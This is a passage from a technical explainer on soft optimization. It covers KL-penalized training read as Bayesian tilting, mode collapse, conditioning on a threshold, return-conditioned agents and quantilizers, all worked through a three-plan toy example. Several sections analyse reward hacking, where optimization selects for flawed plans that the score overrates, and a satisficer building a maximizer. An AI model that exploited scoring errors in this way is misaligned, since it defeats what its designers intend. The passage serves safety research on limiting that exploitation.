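The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. A system that maximizes expected score alone gives no probability to outputs that score below the best, so if one output scores highest, the optimal system produces it every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite loss of fluency and diversity in systems for translation, summarization, dialogue and writing code. In Bayesian terms, dropping the penalty is equivalent to letting λ grow without limit, so that the evidence overwhelms any prior.

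Korbak and colleagues distinguish this collapse from errors in the score. They would not want a language model that could produce only one text, even if the score matched human preferences perfectly. Optimizing the score also selects for its errors, and in the three-plan example the unpenalized optimum produces only flawed plans.

They also compare methods to find out why KL-regularized training works. Reinforcement learning without a KL term leads to degenerate output. Generative Distributional Control, which fits a language model to a target distribution without maximizing a reward, does about as well as KL-regularized training. They conclude that KL-regularized training succeeds because it fits a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. This is reasonable evidence about fluency and diversity, but a method can fit its target perfectly and still give poor results if the score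 used to define the target is wrong.

The algebra doesn't show that exp(λr) is a calibrated likelihood. A likelihood is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the plans it gives a 30% chance of success do succeed. Korbak and colleagues give one case where this could hold. If r(x) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then exp(r(x)) is the probability itself, which people can check by reading the texts. The correct setting is then λ = 1, and the posterior is the original model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

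Most scores aren't log probabilities, so exp(λr) is a likelihood only because the designer chooses to treat it as one. Observations can't determine λ, because a score r with λ = 10 and a score 10r with λ = 1 produce the same posterior.

The meaning of λ also varies with the prior. Dymetman considers scores of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the prior produces correct answers with probability A, the tilted distribution produces them with probability

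A · exp(λ) / (1 − A + A · exp(λ))

A model that is correct 10% of the time needs λ = 4.4 to reach 90%, one that starts at 50% needs 2.2, and one that starts at 90% needs 0. Dymetman therefore prefers to specify the desired success rate and calculate λ from it. This gives λ a clear meaning, but the designer still has to choose the rate, and success here means passing the checker.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings. They also note that it doesn't yet explain why, in experiments, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training on human feedback. The tilted distribution does produce this pattern in a simple case. If scores under the prior follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting raises their mean by λσ² and gives a KL divergence of λ²σ²/2 nats from the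 prior, so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This suggests a possible explanation, but a model partway through training need not be close to any tilted distribution.

Fan calls exp(λr) a "pseudo-likelihood" rather than a likelihood, and calls the tilted distribution a Gibbs posterior, a generalized posterior in which a score or loss takes the place of the log-likelihood. The designer sets a target distribution by choosing the prior, the score and λ, and a training algorithm then tries to fit a model to that target. Fan calls λ a "design knob" that controls how concentrated the target is. This account avoids claiming that the score is evidence in the ordinary sense, but gives up the usual reason for trusting a posterior, which is that it follows from a model of how the evidence arose.

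Fan adds that practical algorithms only approximate the objective. PPO and GRPO, two widely used methods that adjust a model according to the rewards of its own sampled answers, optimize substitutes for it. Fan states that he doesn't claim they reach the tilted distribution. In his experiments with Qwen3 language models, comparable training methods produced nearly identical updates when the sampled answers overlapped well with the target, but different updates when the overlap was poor.

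The three-plan example shows how large the approximation error can be. One way to approximate the target is to draw plans from the prior, weight each by exp(λr) and fit the model to the weighted sample. Suppose λ = 20 and the sample contains 1,000 plans. If exactly one is flawed, it has 35% of the total weight. If none is flawed, which happens 37% of the time, the fitted model draws good plans 98% of the time and has a mean true value of 0.79, compared with 0.52 for the exact optimum. An algorithm can therefore achieve a higher true value than the exact optimum by failing to find the flawed plans, but a larger sample would remove this advantage.

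### The tilted distribution in the three-plan example

With exact tilting, the three-plan example gives the following results.

| Tilt strength λ | Flawed plans | KL divergence (nats) | Expected score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 8% | 1.54 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 35% | 3.16 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 6.86 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

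The expected score rises with λ throughout the table. Mean true value also rises at first, peaks at about 0.68 near λ = 12, and then falls. By λ = 20 it is slightly lower than it would be under the prior, and it tends to 0 as λ grows further.

As λ increases, the mean true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true value and score among the plans the system currently draws, so it peaks where that covariance falls to zero. Under the prior, most of the variation is between ordinary and good plans, and the correlation is 0.94. Near λ = 12 it is about zero, because flawed plans have become common enough to cancel the relationship. At λ = 20 ordinary plans have almost disappeared, the remaining variation is mostly between good and flawed plans, and the correlation is −0.91. A designer who measured the correlation only under the prior would not see this reversal coming.

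Among distributions with the same KL divergence from the prior, the tilted distribution has the highest expected score. If another had a higher score, it would also have a higher value of J, which contradicts the derivation. The tilted distribution also has the lowest KL divergence among distributions with the same expected score. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) minimizes KL divergence subject to a required expected reward and arrives at the same formula, with λ as the multiplier on the requirement.

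The tilted distribution doesn't give the highest mean true value for its KL divergence from the prior. Restricting the prior to good plans, which make up a tenth of it, gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and an expected score and mean true value of 0.80. The tilted distribution with the same divergence, at λ = 15.75, has a higher expected score of 0.82, but 18% of its plans are flawed and its mean true value is only 0.64. A method that raises the expected score with as little divergence as possible will exploit scoring errors wherever they raise it more efficiently than true value does.

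The penalty also applies to an average over all plans, so it sets no fixed limit on how much more probable any one plan can become. At λ = 12, flawed plans are 81 times as common as in the prior, although the distribution's divergence from the prior is only 1.54 nats. The lack of a fixed limit matters most when the error is heavy-tailed.

### Collapse onto a few outputs

Korbak and colleagues present the KL penalty as the way to prevent distribution collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that KL-regularized training still often collapses, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimization, because the tilted distribution is concentrated on a few outputs. Researchers call this mode collapse, where a mode is one of several separate regions of good outputs.

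Their argument rests on the ratio between two outputs in the tilted distribution, from which Z cancels:

ln(π_λ(x₁)/π_λ(x₂)) = ln(p(x₁)/p(x₂)) + λ · (r(x₁) − r(x₂))

Suppose two outputs are equally probable under the prior but their scores differ by 0.1. At λ = 1,000, that difference multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring output by exp(100), or about 10⁴³. The other output is effectively never sampled, however good it is. A reward model's scores can easily differ by 0.1 for reasons no user would care about.

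Now suppose that the scores are equal. This is typical of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The second term is then zero for any λ, so the outputs keep their odds from the prior. Weakening the penalty makes correct answers more common as a group, but a correct answer that starts out 15 times rarer than another correct answer remains 15 times rarer.

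These two results differ in how much they count against the objective. With unequal scores and a large λ, training removes diversity that the prior had, but with equal scores it preserves the prior's balance among correct answers, as Bayes' rule requires when the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. GX-Chen and colleagues count preserving that balance as a failure because they want every high-scoring output to have a high probability. That aim is sensible in drug discovery, one of their test cases, but it differs from staying close to the prior.

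*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* reaches the opposite conclusion from the same formula. That paper (2025) points out that if the prior gives every output some probability, the tilted distribution does too, and it infers that the model cannot collapse. The premise is correct, but a probability of one in 10⁴³ is no practical protection. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a lower bound that makes the point precisely. If the best strategy has a share s of the prior and scores at least Δ more than every other, its share after tilting is at least

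s / (s + (1 − s) · exp(−λΔ))

With s = 1%, Δ = 0.1 and λ = 100, the bound is 99.6%.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across a range of penalty coefficients, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favored. Their formula doesn't fully explain this collapse. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original model's odds between 1 and 2, so unless that model almost never produced a 2, these runs ended up more collapsed than the optimum.

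The training process can also help explain mode collapse. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyzes a simplified model without a KL penalty, in which every correct answer earns the same reward. If one correct answer starts out more probable than each of the others, idealized training eventually gives it all the probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward, and describes the KL penalty as an opposing force that needs careful tuning.

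Another cause, identified by Dymetman, is that the model may be unable to represent the target. With scores of 0 and 1, the tilted distribution approaches the prior conditioned on a correct answer as λ grows, which keeps the full variety of correct answers. If the model cannot represent this limit, a large λ rewards any change that makes the model correct more often, and the easiest such change is often to memorize a few correct answers.

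His example uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and counts a sequence as correct if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the original model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses its third symbol based only on the second, so it can't match the third to the first directly. One simple way to succeed is to copy the previous symbol at each step.

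At λ = 5, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas in the ideal limit the six other correct sequences would have had about 49% between them. At λ = 10, it put 97% on 000 alone. The same restricted model could have come much closer to the ideal limit, but only by giving more incorrect answers, which the objective penalized heavily. Dymetman reports that collapse also occurred at large λ when the model could represent the target, so the training process contributed here too.

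Researchers disagree about whether a different divergence would help. The penalty and the fit to the target both use reverse KL, which averages under the new distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes mode collapse to this choice, because a model minimizing reverse KL can ignore parts of the target with little increase in the divergence. It proposes approximating forward KL, which averages under the target and so penalizes the model for missing any part of it. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that the direction matters mainly for inflexible models. A flexible model can match the target under either divergence, and if the target has only one mode, matching it perfectly won't restore modes the target lacks. Dymetman's example involves an inflexible model, so the two positions are compatible.

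Some developers respond by weakening or removing the penalty. According to the review of this work in *SAGE* (2026), doing so can widen the range of problems a model solves when given many attempts. It also often makes training unstable, and can lower first-attempt accuracy or lead to reward hacking, where the model exploits errors in the score.

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty but change the score. Their method sets a threshold for good outputs and uses the most probable output above it as an anchor. It then adjusts the score of every other output above the threshold so that its final probability equals the anchor's. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs learned to produce both numbers about equally often. On creative questions, the adjusted models also received higher rewards than the standard ones from a second reward model not used in training.

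This adjustment assumes that a high score reflects a high true value. Suppose each kind of plan in the three-plan example is a single output and the threshold is 0.8. Good and flawed plans both pass, and the adjustment makes them equally probable by canceling the prior's 100-to-1 odds. At λ = 12, it raises the share of flawed plans from 8% to 45% and lowers the mean true value from 0.68 to 0.41.

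## Conditioning on a good result instead of the best one

Tempering and KL penalties reduce the effect of a high score, but a higher score still makes a plan more probable. Conditioning on a threshold removes this effect among plans that pass it. The system assumes only that it scored at least b, a level that a fair share of the prior already reaches. Every plan that scores at least b explains this success equally well, so conditioning raises the probability of a plan with a suspiciously high score by the same factor as that of a plan that just passes.

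### A score of at least b

If each plan has a fixed score, its likelihood is 1 when r(x) ≥ b and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives

P(x | r ≥ b) = p(x) / P(r ≥ b) for plans with r(x) ≥ b, and 0 for the rest

Every plan that passes has the same density ratio to the prior, 1/P(r ≥ b), so these plans keep the same relative probabilities as under the prior. A higher b raises the score but makes the system's plans less typical of the prior.

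In the three-plan example, the result depends only on which kinds of plan pass.

| Threshold b | Share of the prior that passes | Flawed plans | KL divergence (nats) | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 100% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.53 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.8 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 2.29 | 0.79 |
| Above 0.8, up to 1.0 | 0.1% | 100% | 6.91 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives a higher mean true value than tilting at any strength, for which the maximum is about 0.68. At its best setting, the tilt makes flawed plans 81 times as common as in the prior, while the threshold makes them 9.9 times as common, the same factor as for good plans.

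As the last row shows, a designer who asks for 0.81 instead of 0.80 gets only flawed plans. She can reduce this risk by using the prior to set b, for example at the score that one plan in ten reaches. This makes the method a quantilizer when the plan alone determines the score.

### A graded threshold

A hard threshold also causes practical trouble, because a learning algorithm gets no guidance from plans whose likelihood is exactly zero. Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* suggests a smooth version for reinforcement learning:

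likelihood of x = σ((r(x) − b)/a), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

σ is the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. The positive width a sets how gradually plans pass.

As a shrinks toward zero, the curve becomes a step, which is the hard threshold again. When b is far above any attainable score, z is very negative, so the 1 in the denominator is negligible next to exp(−z) and the likelihood is approximately exp((r − b)/a). The factor exp(−b/a) is the same for every plan, so this is an exponential tilt with λ = 1/a.

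Between these limits, the logarithm of the likelihood rises almost linearly while the score is well below b, then flattens above it. Kolb therefore describes the method as smoothly capping the return, the total reward that a plan collects. An existing algorithm for KL-regularized planning needs little change beyond that cap, but it does have to track the reward collected so far, because the value of another unit of reward depends on how close the total is to b.

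With a = 0.05, the three-plan example gives the following results.

| Threshold b | Hard threshold: mean true value | Graded threshold: flawed plans | Graded threshold: mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.9% | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 1.8% | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 6.7% | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 21% | 0.62 |
| Far above 1.0 | No plan passes | 35% | 0.52 |

The last row matches the tilted distribution at λ = 20. A graded threshold does slightly worse than a sharp one when b is well placed and much better when b is slightly too high, because good plans that narrowly miss b keep some likelihood. The benefit depends on the width a. At b = 0.9, reducing a from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the share of flawed plans from 6.7% to more than 99%.

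Kolb's document is a plan for experiments and contains no results. It proposes building environments where the score is wrong and the true value is known, then comparing the capped algorithm with the standard one.

### When the system treats luck as a choice

So far each plan has had a fixed score. When outcomes are partly random, conditioning can also favor gambles that happen to succeed, and how strongly it does so depends on the method.

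Suppose the prior assigns equal probability to two actions. The safe action always returns 1. The gamble returns 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, so its average return is 0.6. Only the gamble can return 3, so a system that conditions on a return of 3 always chooses the gamble and gets 0 four times in five.

Conditioning on a return of at least 1 does better. Under the prior, the probability of taking the safe action and reaching that return is 0.5, and the probability of gambling and reaching it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. After conditioning, the safe action has probability 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

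| Method | Safe action | Gamble | Average return received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Condition on a return of 3 | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Condition on a return of at least 1 | 83% | 17% | 0.93 |
| Exact tilt, λ = 2 | 8% | 92% | 0.63 |
| Tilt with chances held fixed, λ = 2 | 69% | 31% | 0.88 |

The exact tilt in the fourth row weights each combination of action and outcome by exp(2r). The safe action gets a weight of exp(2), or 7.4. The gamble gets the average over its outcomes, 0.2 × exp(6) + 0.8 × exp(0), or 81.5, almost all of which comes from the winning outcome. The tilt therefore treats the gamble as if it gave a guaranteed reward of ln(81.5)/2, or 2.2, although its average reward is only 0.6. A smaller λ reduces this overvaluation, but for any λ above about 0.45 the system still chooses the gamble more than half the time.

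Levine attributes this to a false assumption of control. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of outcomes as well as those of actions. In the tilted distribution, the gamble wins 99% of the time instead of 20%. This amounts to assuming that the agent can influence its luck, subject to some penalty, so the agent picks an action that would be excellent if that assumption were true.

His repair forbids any change to the environment's chances. For a single choice it works as follows.

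1. Consider only distributions in which the agent chooses an action a with some probability π(a) and each outcome then follows with its real probability given a.
2. Among these, find the one closest in KL divergence to the exact posterior.
3. In the KL divergence from the prior, the outcome probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, leaving only KL(π ‖ p) over actions.
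4. The objective is now the average return minus (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ p), the same as for a fixed score, with each action's average return in place of its score. The solution is π(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(λ · E[r | a]).

The averaging now happens inside the exponential. At λ = 2, the safe action gets a weight of exp(2) = 7.4 and the gamble gets exp(1.2) = 3.3, so the system chooses the safe action 69% of the time. Increasing λ makes the system choose the safe action more often, whereas with the exact tilt it made the system gamble more. In a longer task, the repair replaces the optimistic average with the ordinary one at every step. Levine shows that this is a form of variational inference. It still approximates the posterior, but the agent can change only its own actions.

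Applying the same repair to a threshold makes the system too cautious. With b = 0.5 and a = 0.1, exact conditioning chooses the safe action 83% of the time, and the repair, which holds the chances fixed, raises this to 98%. The repair averages the logarithm of the likelihood, which falls without limit for a failing outcome as a shrinks. With a narrow enough threshold, the system would reject a plan that passes 99 times in 100 in favor of one certain to pass. Kolb notes that a policy conditioned on a threshold can be either risk-seeking or risk-averse, and that the standard repair would need further adjustment. Quantilization as originally formulated avoids the issue by ranking whole policies by their expected value, but Kolb considers it infeasible to turn that ranking into separate decisions at each step.

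### Systems trained to act on a requested return

Some systems learn this kind of conditioning through offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of past behavior and cannot try anything new while learning. Methods designed for live interaction often do badly in this setting, and *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) attributes this to actions missing from the collection and to extrapolation errors.

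The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built on the type of neural network used for language models. They labeled every step of every recorded episode with the return still to come and trained the network to predict the recorded action from that label and the recent history. In use, the operator supplies a target return in place of the label. After each action, the program lowers the target by the reward received, and the network predicts the next action.

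*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the policy that such training aims for. If β is the behavior in the records, s the current state, R the requested return and f the density of returns in the records, then

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · f(R | s, a) / f(R | s)

This is Bayes' rule with recorded behavior as the prior. R can also be a list of several returns, so a designer can request a level of safety along with a level of performance.

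In the 2021 experiments, raising the target raised the return on every task. On the video game Pong and two simulated walking tasks, the achieved return matched the target almost perfectly.

Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler way to condition on a good result. They ranked the data by the return of the episode it came from, kept only the top fraction, and trained a network to imitate that fraction. The table gives average scores over eight robot-control datasets, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

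| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitate all the data | 39.5 |
| Imitate the top 40% | 49.4 |
| Imitate the top 25% | 52.7 |
| Imitate the top 10% | 56.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 56.1 |

Discarding data can also lower performance. On the video game Breakout, where there were far fewer records, imitating the top 10% scored 28.5, compared with 138.9 for imitating everything and 267.5 for the Decision Transformer. The strict threshold left too little data to learn from, while the Decision Transformer could still learn how the game works from poor episodes. The researchers could also find the best fraction only by testing several in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

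Conditioning can move a system far from its prior if the successes are real. In one task, an agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later, and random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, and a network that imitated only the successful episodes reached 95.1%. Conditioning on success gives a density ratio of about 32 and a KL divergence of 3.5 nats. That is more than the 2.3 nats for the 0.8 threshold in the three-plan example, but there were no flawed successes to select because the designers wanted the agent to open the door.

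### Luck in the records

Most of these tests used environments with little or no randomness, where repeating a successful sequence of actions succeeds again. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that conditioning on a good return can fail when outcomes are random. In its simplest test, an agent chose among two gambles and an action that always paid 1. One gamble lost 2.5 on average but sometimes paid 1. Among the records with a return of 1, a third came from that gamble and the rest from the safe action, so a perfect imitator of those records earns 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or −0.17, on average. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

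They also proved that, given unlimited data, a policy of this kind reliably achieves a goal if and only if conditioning on the goal doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's outcomes. In the earlier two-action example, conditioning on a return of 3 raises the gamble's chance of winning from 20% to 100%, so the policy can't reliably achieve that return.

Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average that excludes luck.

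1. A network sorts the episodes into clusters. Training rewards it when the cluster label helps to predict the agent's actions and penalizes it when the label helps to predict how the environment responded.
2. A second network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A policy learns to imitate the recorded actions given that average, and the operator requests an average return instead of a particular one.

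In the two-action example, ideal clusters would separate the safe episodes, which average 1, from the gambles, which average 0.6. Winning and losing gambles would share a label, so a request for 1 would always produce the safe action.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning, a strong method that estimates the value of each action. The first of their two harder tasks was a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the agent earns a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The best average return was 0.57 for the Decision Transformer, 0.70 for Conservative Q-Learning and 0.81 for ESPER. They could vary ESPER's win rate from about 30% to 80% by changing the target. Training on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them brought ESPER's results closer to the targets but did not improve the Decision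 Transformer.

The second task was Connect Four against an opponent that failed to defend the rightmost column 20% of the time. Some of the recorded play consisted of stacking pieces there. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, ESPER reached 0.99 and Conservative Q-Learning 0.61. The paper's results table lists 0.8 for the Decision Transformer, but its text says the return could not exceed 0.2, equivalent to winning 60% of games. ESPER did better by either figure, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

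ESPER depends on a good model of how the environment responds. Paster and colleagues warn that the clustering may fail without one, and that the training can be sensitive to its settings. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023), Li, Nie and colleagues argue that such models are hard to learn for traffic, where the outcome of a turn depends on whether another driver yields. Their system instead trains two networks to predict the return, one of which is also given what the environment did next. If the two predictions differ greatly, chance has a large effect at that step.

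During those steps the system ignores the target and imitates the recorded drivers. Elsewhere it uses a target that covers only the reward up to the next uncertain stretch. It therefore conditions on success only where its own actions largely determine it, and otherwise follows the prior. In a driving simulator, this improved the overall driving score over strong alternatives by 5.2 percentage points in familiar scenarios and 6.5 in new ones.

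### Targets beyond the data

An operator can request any return, including one that no recorded episode achieved. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) uses separate symbols for the recorded return and the requested one. The distinction matters because training compares the network's predictions with recorded actions only for returns that occurred. At a higher target, f(R | s) is zero, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. The network still produces an action, which depends on how it extrapolates. That action may be sensible or useless, and the training loss is the same in both cases.

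The extrapolation sometimes works. On the video game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues obtained higher returns by requesting more than the best episode in the data had earned. But the operator cannot know in advance whether it will work. A reasonable target can also become unreasonable during an episode. After a run of bad luck, the remaining target stays high while the time left shrinks, until no recorded episode earned that much from a similar position.

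The records may contain every part of a good course of action without containing the whole. Suppose one commuter took a fast route to the station and a slow one from there to the office, and another did the reverse. Combining the two fast halves gives a better trip than either commuter made, so its return is higher than any in the records. In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove that return-conditioned learning cannot in general combine records in this way. For any such method that uses only the current state and target return, they construct a deterministic task in which the records include every action in every state, yet the policy falls short of the best return by at least 0.5.

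This limit comes from treating the records as the whole prior. Zhou and colleagues learn one model of the recorded behavior and another of the environment, and use both to generate new episodes, some of which combine the fast halves. Conditioning on high returns among those episodes can find the better trip. However, the returns come from the learned environment model, so a simulated success may reflect an error in that model.

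A more cautious approach is to choose the target from returns that the system has seen or can predict. Chen and colleagues did a version of this on a shortest-path problem. They trained a network only on random walks to predict both returns and actions. They then favored the higher returns among those the network predicted were possible, and generated actions to match. The network found optimal paths. This method keeps the target within the range of the data, but on a task with randomness it would still favor the luckiest return available.

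In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) stayed within the data by dividing returns into bins and conditioning on the top one. Their score measured how close a generated customer-service reply came in meaning to what a human agent had written. They counted a reply as a success if its similarity was above 0.6, which they judged close enough. They also tried imitating only the successful replies. These methods raised the average reward by 1.5% to 5%, depending on the dataset, without making the text less fluent by the usual statistical measure. High returns in this setting aren't due to lucky transitions, because adding a given word to a reply always produces the same longer reply.

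*Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Real-time Generative Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no target return. It trains a trajectory generator, weighting each recorded trajectory in proportion to the exponential of its return, measured from the median return in the data. The generator learns to approximate the tilted distribution, so nobody can request an impossible return. But the weights depend on the returns that trajectories actually received, so when outcomes are random, the method favors lucky gambles, as the exact tilt does.

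### Raising the threshold in steps

Designers of proteins and other molecules face a related problem when they search for sequences that score highly on an oracle, a learned predictor of a property such as how brightly a protein glows. The oracle may be badly wrong far from its training data, so a search that only maximizes its output may propose proteins that won't fold. In *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019) fit a generative prior to the oracle's training sequences, then condition that prior on a high predicted value. The prior therefore represents the region where the oracle is likely to be accurate.

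High values are rare under the prior, so drawing samples from it and keeping only the high ones would take far too long. The method instead approaches the event gradually.

1. Set the first threshold, γ, at a chosen percentile of the oracle's predictions for the original sequences, low enough that many pass.
2. Draw sequences from the current search model, which starts out equal to the prior.
3. Give each sequence x the weight P(y ≥ γ | x) · p(x)/q(x), where y is the property, p is the original prior and q is the search model.
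4. Fit the search model to the weighted sequences.
5. Move the threshold up to the same percentile of the oracle's predictions for sequences from the new search model, and repeat from step 2.

The factor p(x)/q(x) stops the search from counting the same evidence repeatedly. In the three-plan example, the graded threshold at b = 0.9 weights flawed plans 7.4 times as heavily as good ones. If each round starts from the previous result without correction, this weighting compounds, and flawed plans make up 80% of the total after three rounds. With the correction, they stay at 6.7% however many rounds the search takes. Three uncorrected rounds have the same effect as raising the likelihood to the power 3, which is the opposite of tempering.

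*Design by adaptive sampling* (2018), an earlier paper by Brookes and Listgarten, argued against a prior of this kind because it could restrict the search unnecessarily. In the 2019 paper, Brookes and colleagues recommend the earlier method only when the designer is certain the oracle is unbiased. They also discuss a rival approach that retrains its generator on sequences above a fixed threshold and replaces old samples slowly. This approach stays near the original data for a while, but it has no clear rule for when to stop.

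Brookes and colleagues illustrate their method on a one-dimensional problem with two oracles, one trained on half of the range and the other on all of it. With either oracle, the most probable design under the conditioned prior had a higher true value than the design with the highest predicted value. The search model also came close to the exact conditional distribution. In this constructed example, the prior happens to favor the better designs.

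The prior can influence the result only because the oracle's predictions include uncertainty. In the maximization version of the method, the final event is a property value y at least as high as γ, the oracle's highest mean prediction. If the oracle's predictions had no uncertainty, this event would have a likelihood of zero for all but the top-scoring designs, and the prior could affect only the relative probabilities of those designs. If the oracle's errors follow a normal distribution, P(y ≥ γ | x) rises smoothly with the predicted value, much like the sigmoid, with a width set by the oracle's uncertainty.

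That uncertainty can mislead the search when the threshold is too high. Suppose the oracle predicts 1.0 for one design with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.5 for another with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a threshold of 1.0, the first design passes with probability 50% and the second with probability 16%. With a threshold of 1.5, the first would have to exceed its prediction by five standard deviations and the second by only two, which makes the second about 79,000 times as likely to pass. The search then favors the design with the less certain prediction, just as conditioning on a return of 3 favors the gamble.

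## Quantilizers: sampling from the best fraction of a trusted distribution

A designer who sets a threshold has to guess how many plans reach it. A quantilizer instead fixes the share of plans that pass, q, and draws at random from that top fraction of the prior.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her workshop paper, suggests a prior that gives each action the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer then behaves like a compromise between that person and a system that maximizes the score.

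The announcement presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. A known problem with satisficing is that a satisficer may build a maximizer, since that can be a way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer can also do this, but only with limited probability. If people would almost never hand a task to a maximizer, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

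### The limit on hidden costs

A quantilizer draws plan x with probability

Q(x) = p(x)/q if x ranks above the cutoff, and 0 if it ranks below

A plan that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is at most p(x)/q. So no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the prior.

Taylor's guarantee follows from this limit. Suppose the score never underestimates a plan, and let the hidden cost c(x) be the amount by which it overestimates plan x. If the hidden cost averages k under the prior, its average under the quantilizer is

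Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ Σ (p(x)/q) · c(x) = k/q

The inequality holds because c(x) is never negative, so replacing Q(x) with a value at least as large cannot lower the sum. The mean true value is therefore at least the expected score minus k/q.

For example, suppose a person trading shares would accidentally cause a market crash on one day in a million. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of that person's actions causes a crash on at most one day in 10,000, even if crashes don't affect how it scores actions.

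In the three-plan example, only flawed plans have a hidden cost. That cost is 1.0 for each flawed plan, and flawed plans make up 0.1% of the prior, so k is 0.001.

| Fraction q | Flawed plans | Expected score | Limit on hidden cost (k/q) | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the prior) | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.001 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.56 | 0.002 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
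| 1% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |

The hidden cost reaches its limit in every row because the flawed plans score highest, so each cut keeps all of them. Moving from q = 10% to q = 1% raises the expected score by only 0.02 but the hidden cost by 0.09.

The designer can estimate k by checking plans drawn from the prior. Suppose she checks 1,000 and finds none flawed. If more than 0.3% of plans in the prior were flawed, she would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. If no plan can cost more than 1.0, she can be fairly confident that k is at most 0.003. At q = 10%, the hidden cost is then at most 0.03. Without a limit on the cost of a single plan, a clean sample is much weaker evidence that k is small, because one disaster in a million plans could still dominate the average.

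The guarantee is only useful if errors are rare under the prior. Suppose flawed plans make up 5% of the prior and ordinary plans fall to 85%. Half of the top tenth is now flawed, and its mean true value is 0.40, below the prior's 0.505. Raising q to 15% keeps all the good plans and gives 0.53, which is only slightly better than sampling from the prior directly. The designer should at least notice the flawed plans beforehand, since a sample of 100 plans from the prior would contain one more than 99% of the time.

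The same reasoning applies to choosing between states of the world instead of plans. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes an agent that observes the wrong reward in some states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If 1% of states are corrupt and 20% pass the threshold, the chance that it picks a corrupt state is at most 5%. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward is close to zero when corrupt states are rare enough.

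### The best strategy against an adversary

Suppose an adversary sees the system's distribution π and can then choose any nonnegative hidden cost that averages k under the prior. Taylor proved that no strategy has a better guarantee against this adversary than a quantilizer with a suitable q.

1. Let t be the largest density ratio π(x)/p(x), and let x* be a plan that has this ratio. The adversary can give x* a hidden cost of k/p(x*) and every other plan a cost of zero. This averages k under the prior, as required.
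2. The system's average cost is then π(x*) · k/p(x*), or t · k. The adversary cannot do more damage than this, because no plan has become more than t times as likely. The guaranteed true value is therefore E_π[r] − t · k.
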